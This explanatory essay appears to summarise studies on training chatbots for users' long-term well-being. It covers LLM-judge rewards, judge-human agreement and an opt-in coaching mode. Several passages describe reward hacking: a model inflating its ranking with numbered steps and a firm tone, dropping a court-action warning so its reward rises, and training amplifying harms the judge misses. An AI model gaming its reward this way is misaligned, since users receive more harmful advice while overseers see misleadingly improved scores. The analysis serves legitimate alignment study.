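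That claim could mean that people who find a message effective are more likely to change than people who don't, perhaps because they already wanted to. It could also mean that messages people find more effective change more behaviour than other messages. Only the second meaning would support ranking replies, because a developer chooses between replies, not between people. The donation study by Maier and colleagues made this second kind of comparison, between two kinds of adviser, and found that how convincing people found the advice was a poor guide to how much they gave.

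Even if judged persuasiveness reliably predicted actual persuasiveness, that would support only half of the forecast, because a reply can be very good at getting the man to do something that doesn't help him. Also, people in both kinds of research usually judge messages they received themselves, whereas the raters in the advice studies judge on behalf of a stranger.

### Is a rough forecast better than none?

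A longer-term ranking can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose raters think the man would prefer the comforting reply tonight but that the plan will help him more later. If one of these replies really would help him more later, exactly one of the two rankings puts it first. A developer who cares about later benefit and has to choose between the rankings should therefore use the longer-term one if it is right in more than half of such cases.

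The forecast might not meet even that low standard. An immediate ranking also contains information about later benefit, because people persist with things they enjoy, as Woolley and colleagues found with New Year's resolutions. If raters underestimate how much a pleasant reply helps the man keep going, the immediate ranking could predict later benefit better than the longer-term ranking does.

Being right 55% of the time is also less reassuring in training than in a single choice, because the mistakes in the other 45% of cases may follow a pattern. If raters consistently expect grieving people to benefit from practical steps when they mostly need company, a model trained on those rankings will repeat that mistake with grieving people who write to it.

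Hindsight feedback is a compromise between a forecast and a full trial. A person judges the response after learning some of its consequences, as participants in the browser study sometimes could. By then, the person may know that the lender refused or that the policy no longer exists. But the judgment is still subjective. The person may blame good advice for bad luck, or approve of bad advice because they have already acted on it and don't want to feel foolish.

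Real consequences take time to appear, so a researcher could instead give raters a plausible account of the following month before they rank the replies. This would make them think concretely about what the lender might do. However, whoever writes the account is then making the forecast. If a language model writes it and portrays the lender as generous, the plan will look good whether or not real lenders are generous.

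### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who also conducted the July study, argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next reply. Success in this mode would depend on delayed outcomes such as less regret, clearer thinking and progress towards the user's goals.

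They compare the mode to a mentor who doesn't praise every idea, or a therapist who doesn't accept every story a client tells. We trust such people partly because they will say unwelcome things. The user would pick a role for the chatbot, such as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks through problems with him, or a coach that challenges him. If the chatbot disagreed with him, it would have to give a reason, and he could overrule it.

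Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that delayed outcomes are difficult to use in training. If the man is out of debt by the summer, the cause might be the chatbot's reply, a pay rise or his sister's help. Even if the chatbot was the cause, it is hard to tell which of its replies helped. This credit-assignment problem gets worse as the delay grows, so developers train on signals that are available immediately, such as approval.

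A longer-term ranking is another proxy (a measurable substitute for what the developer wants), though an appealing one because it is also available immediately. Anderson and colleagues warn that training on a proxy can produce models that score well without achieving the real goal. A model trained on longer-term rankings would learn what raters believe is good for people. If raters associate numbered steps and a firm tone with lasting benefit, the model can earn higher rankings by adding both to any advice, good or bad.

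### Who decides what is good for him?

Political theorists call a representative a delegate if she votes as her constituents want, and a trustee if she votes for what she thinks is best for them. A model trained on users' own immediate choices is closer to a delegate. One trained on strangers' longer-term rankings is closer to a trustee, though nobody chose the July raters to represent the people who wrote the posts.

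The man with the loan asked how to stop worrying, not how to repay the lender. A rater who ranks the plan first for later benefit may be right that paying off the debt is the best cure for worry, but she may also be replacing his goal with her own. The July wording encourages this by listing responsibility among the things that make a reply helpful. If someone values loyalty to family above financial independence, or rest above self-improvement, a model trained this way could keep steering him towards a life he doesn't want.

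Anderson and colleagues take the danger seriously and note that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it. An opt-in mode that lets the user overrule the chatbot deals with much of the problem, because he has agreed to be challenged. But he may not share a group of strangers' view of what makes a good life. He can also only overrule suggestions the chatbot makes, and he can't tell which ones training has made it less likely to offer.

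The opt-in approach also depends on people turning the mode on. Only a minority of the students in the CHI survey chose a coach, and people who want reassurance in the moment may be the least likely to choose one. Making the mode the default would reach them, but without their consent.

Developers could reduce the conflict by asking users what they are trying to achieve and having raters judge progress towards that goal. If a user wants to worry less by the summer, for example, raters could judge which reply would most help him do that. They would still have to make a forecast, but he would have chosen the goal. Asking him later whether he is glad he got that advice would also help. His answer could be wrong, since a flattering chatbot might have left him both worse off and grateful, but it is evidence about his values that a stranger can't provide.

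### Turning the ratings into a reward

The July study didn't train any model on longer-term rankings. Kumar, Vold and colleagues used those rankings only to evaluate finished models. For the quality-trained and two-step models, they turned the five rating statements into a reward, the number that training tries to increase:

reward = [tone fit + understanding + truth + (8 − harm) + (8 − bloat)] / 5

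During training, the model wrote eight replies to each situation. The language model Gemma-4-31B-it rated each reply on the five statements, and training made replies with higher rewards more likely. The researchers describe the reward as a training target, not a validated measure of welfare. The study can't show what a model would learn from the longer-term rankings themselves.

The payday-loan reply showed that an average can hide harm, and training can make this worse. Suppose a reply gets 5 for tone fit, 6 for understanding, 5 for truth, 2 for harm and 5 for bloat, for a reward of 5.0. The model then drops a long warning about court action. The judge doesn't notice that the reply is now less honest and rates it 6, 6, 5, 3 and 3. The reward rises to 5.4 even though the reply is more harmful. That 0.4 increase is about as large as Gemma's gain from the whole quality-training run, which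 raised its average score from 5.10 to 5.48.

### How well the judges match people

Before using Gemma, the researchers compared its ratings with people's ratings in the first July study. They did the same for Qwen3.5-27B, a second model they used to check the results. The table shows how strongly each judge's ratings correlated with people's average rating of the same reply.

| Criterion | Gemma | Qwen |
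|---|---|---|
| Tone fit | .57 | .63 |
| Situation understanding | .41 | .52 |
| Truth and accountability | .32 | .37 |
| Potential harm | .31 | .43 |
| Unnecessary bloat | .46 | .29 |

These correlations are modest. At .63, a judge's scores account for about 40% of the variation in people's ratings, and at .29, about 8%. Part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from noise in the human ratings, because only about five people rated each reply. If two people's ratings of the same reply correlate at just .2, even a perfect judge could reach only about .75 against an average of five.

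The judges also agreed with the majority of people on about 72% to 73% of ranked pairs, but many of these pairs were easy. Three of the six sources were the unpopular imitation models, so nine of the fifteen possible pairs compared an imitation with a better source. The published win rates imply that people preferred the better source about 72% to 75% of the time in those nine pairs. A judge that always ranked the imitations lower and guessed on the other six pairs would match an individual rater about 64% of the time. It would probably match the majority somewhat more often, because majority preferences are less erratic than individual ones.

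Training needs finer distinctions than that, because the judge has to compare eight replies from the same model. When the researchers looked only at replies from the same source, the correlations fell to between .17 and .39. They conclude that the judges are useful for comparing sources but less useful for making fine distinctions or judging new models. Both limits matter for reinforcement learning, which depends on fine distinctions and produces new models.

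To test how far a model might exploit Gemma's mistakes, the researchers had Gemma pick the best of 64 replies to each of 256 situations, and had Qwen score the same picks. The improvement in Qwen's scores was only 56% as large as in Gemma's, so much of the apparent gain may have been particular to Gemma. The actual training run looked better. Qwen's average score rose from 5.05 to 5.46, slightly more than Gemma's did. But the researchers point out that Gemma and Qwen could be making the same mistakes.

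### Where people saw more harm

The second human study suggests that the judges overestimated the two-step model's benefits. They predicted that it would gain 0.98 points on truth and accountability compared with the baseline, and people saw a gain of 0.15. The judges may use more of the scale than people do, which would make their differences larger, but that can't explain the result for harm, where they predicted an improvement and people saw a deterioration.

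One likely reason is that the researchers checked the judges on a different kind of harm. In the first study, the replies people considered most harmful came from the imitation models, and many were harsh or cynical. A judge can match people fairly well on such replies by noticing contempt. If the danger in the two-step model's replies comes from acting on more demanding advice, it is harder to notice.

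Training can also amplify a judge's errors. Some of the eight replies to a situation will get a high reward because they are good, and others because the judge missed something wrong with them. Training reinforces both, so over many rounds the harms the judge misses may become more common, even as those it detects should become rarer. The judge would then rate the model as safer than before, while people would rate it as less safe. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the people could be the ones who are wrong, since their harm ratings are also forecasts.

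The disagreement shows that a developer shouldn't rely on the reward to judge safety. To stop other qualities from offsetting harm, she could reject any reply above a fixed harm rating before averaging the other four criteria. This wouldn't catch harm that the judge misses, so she would also need to have people rate the new model's replies at intervals during training, and correct the judge when its harm ratings diverge from theirs. She could then follow up with some of the people who received the advice to find out whether the raters or the judge had been more accurate.
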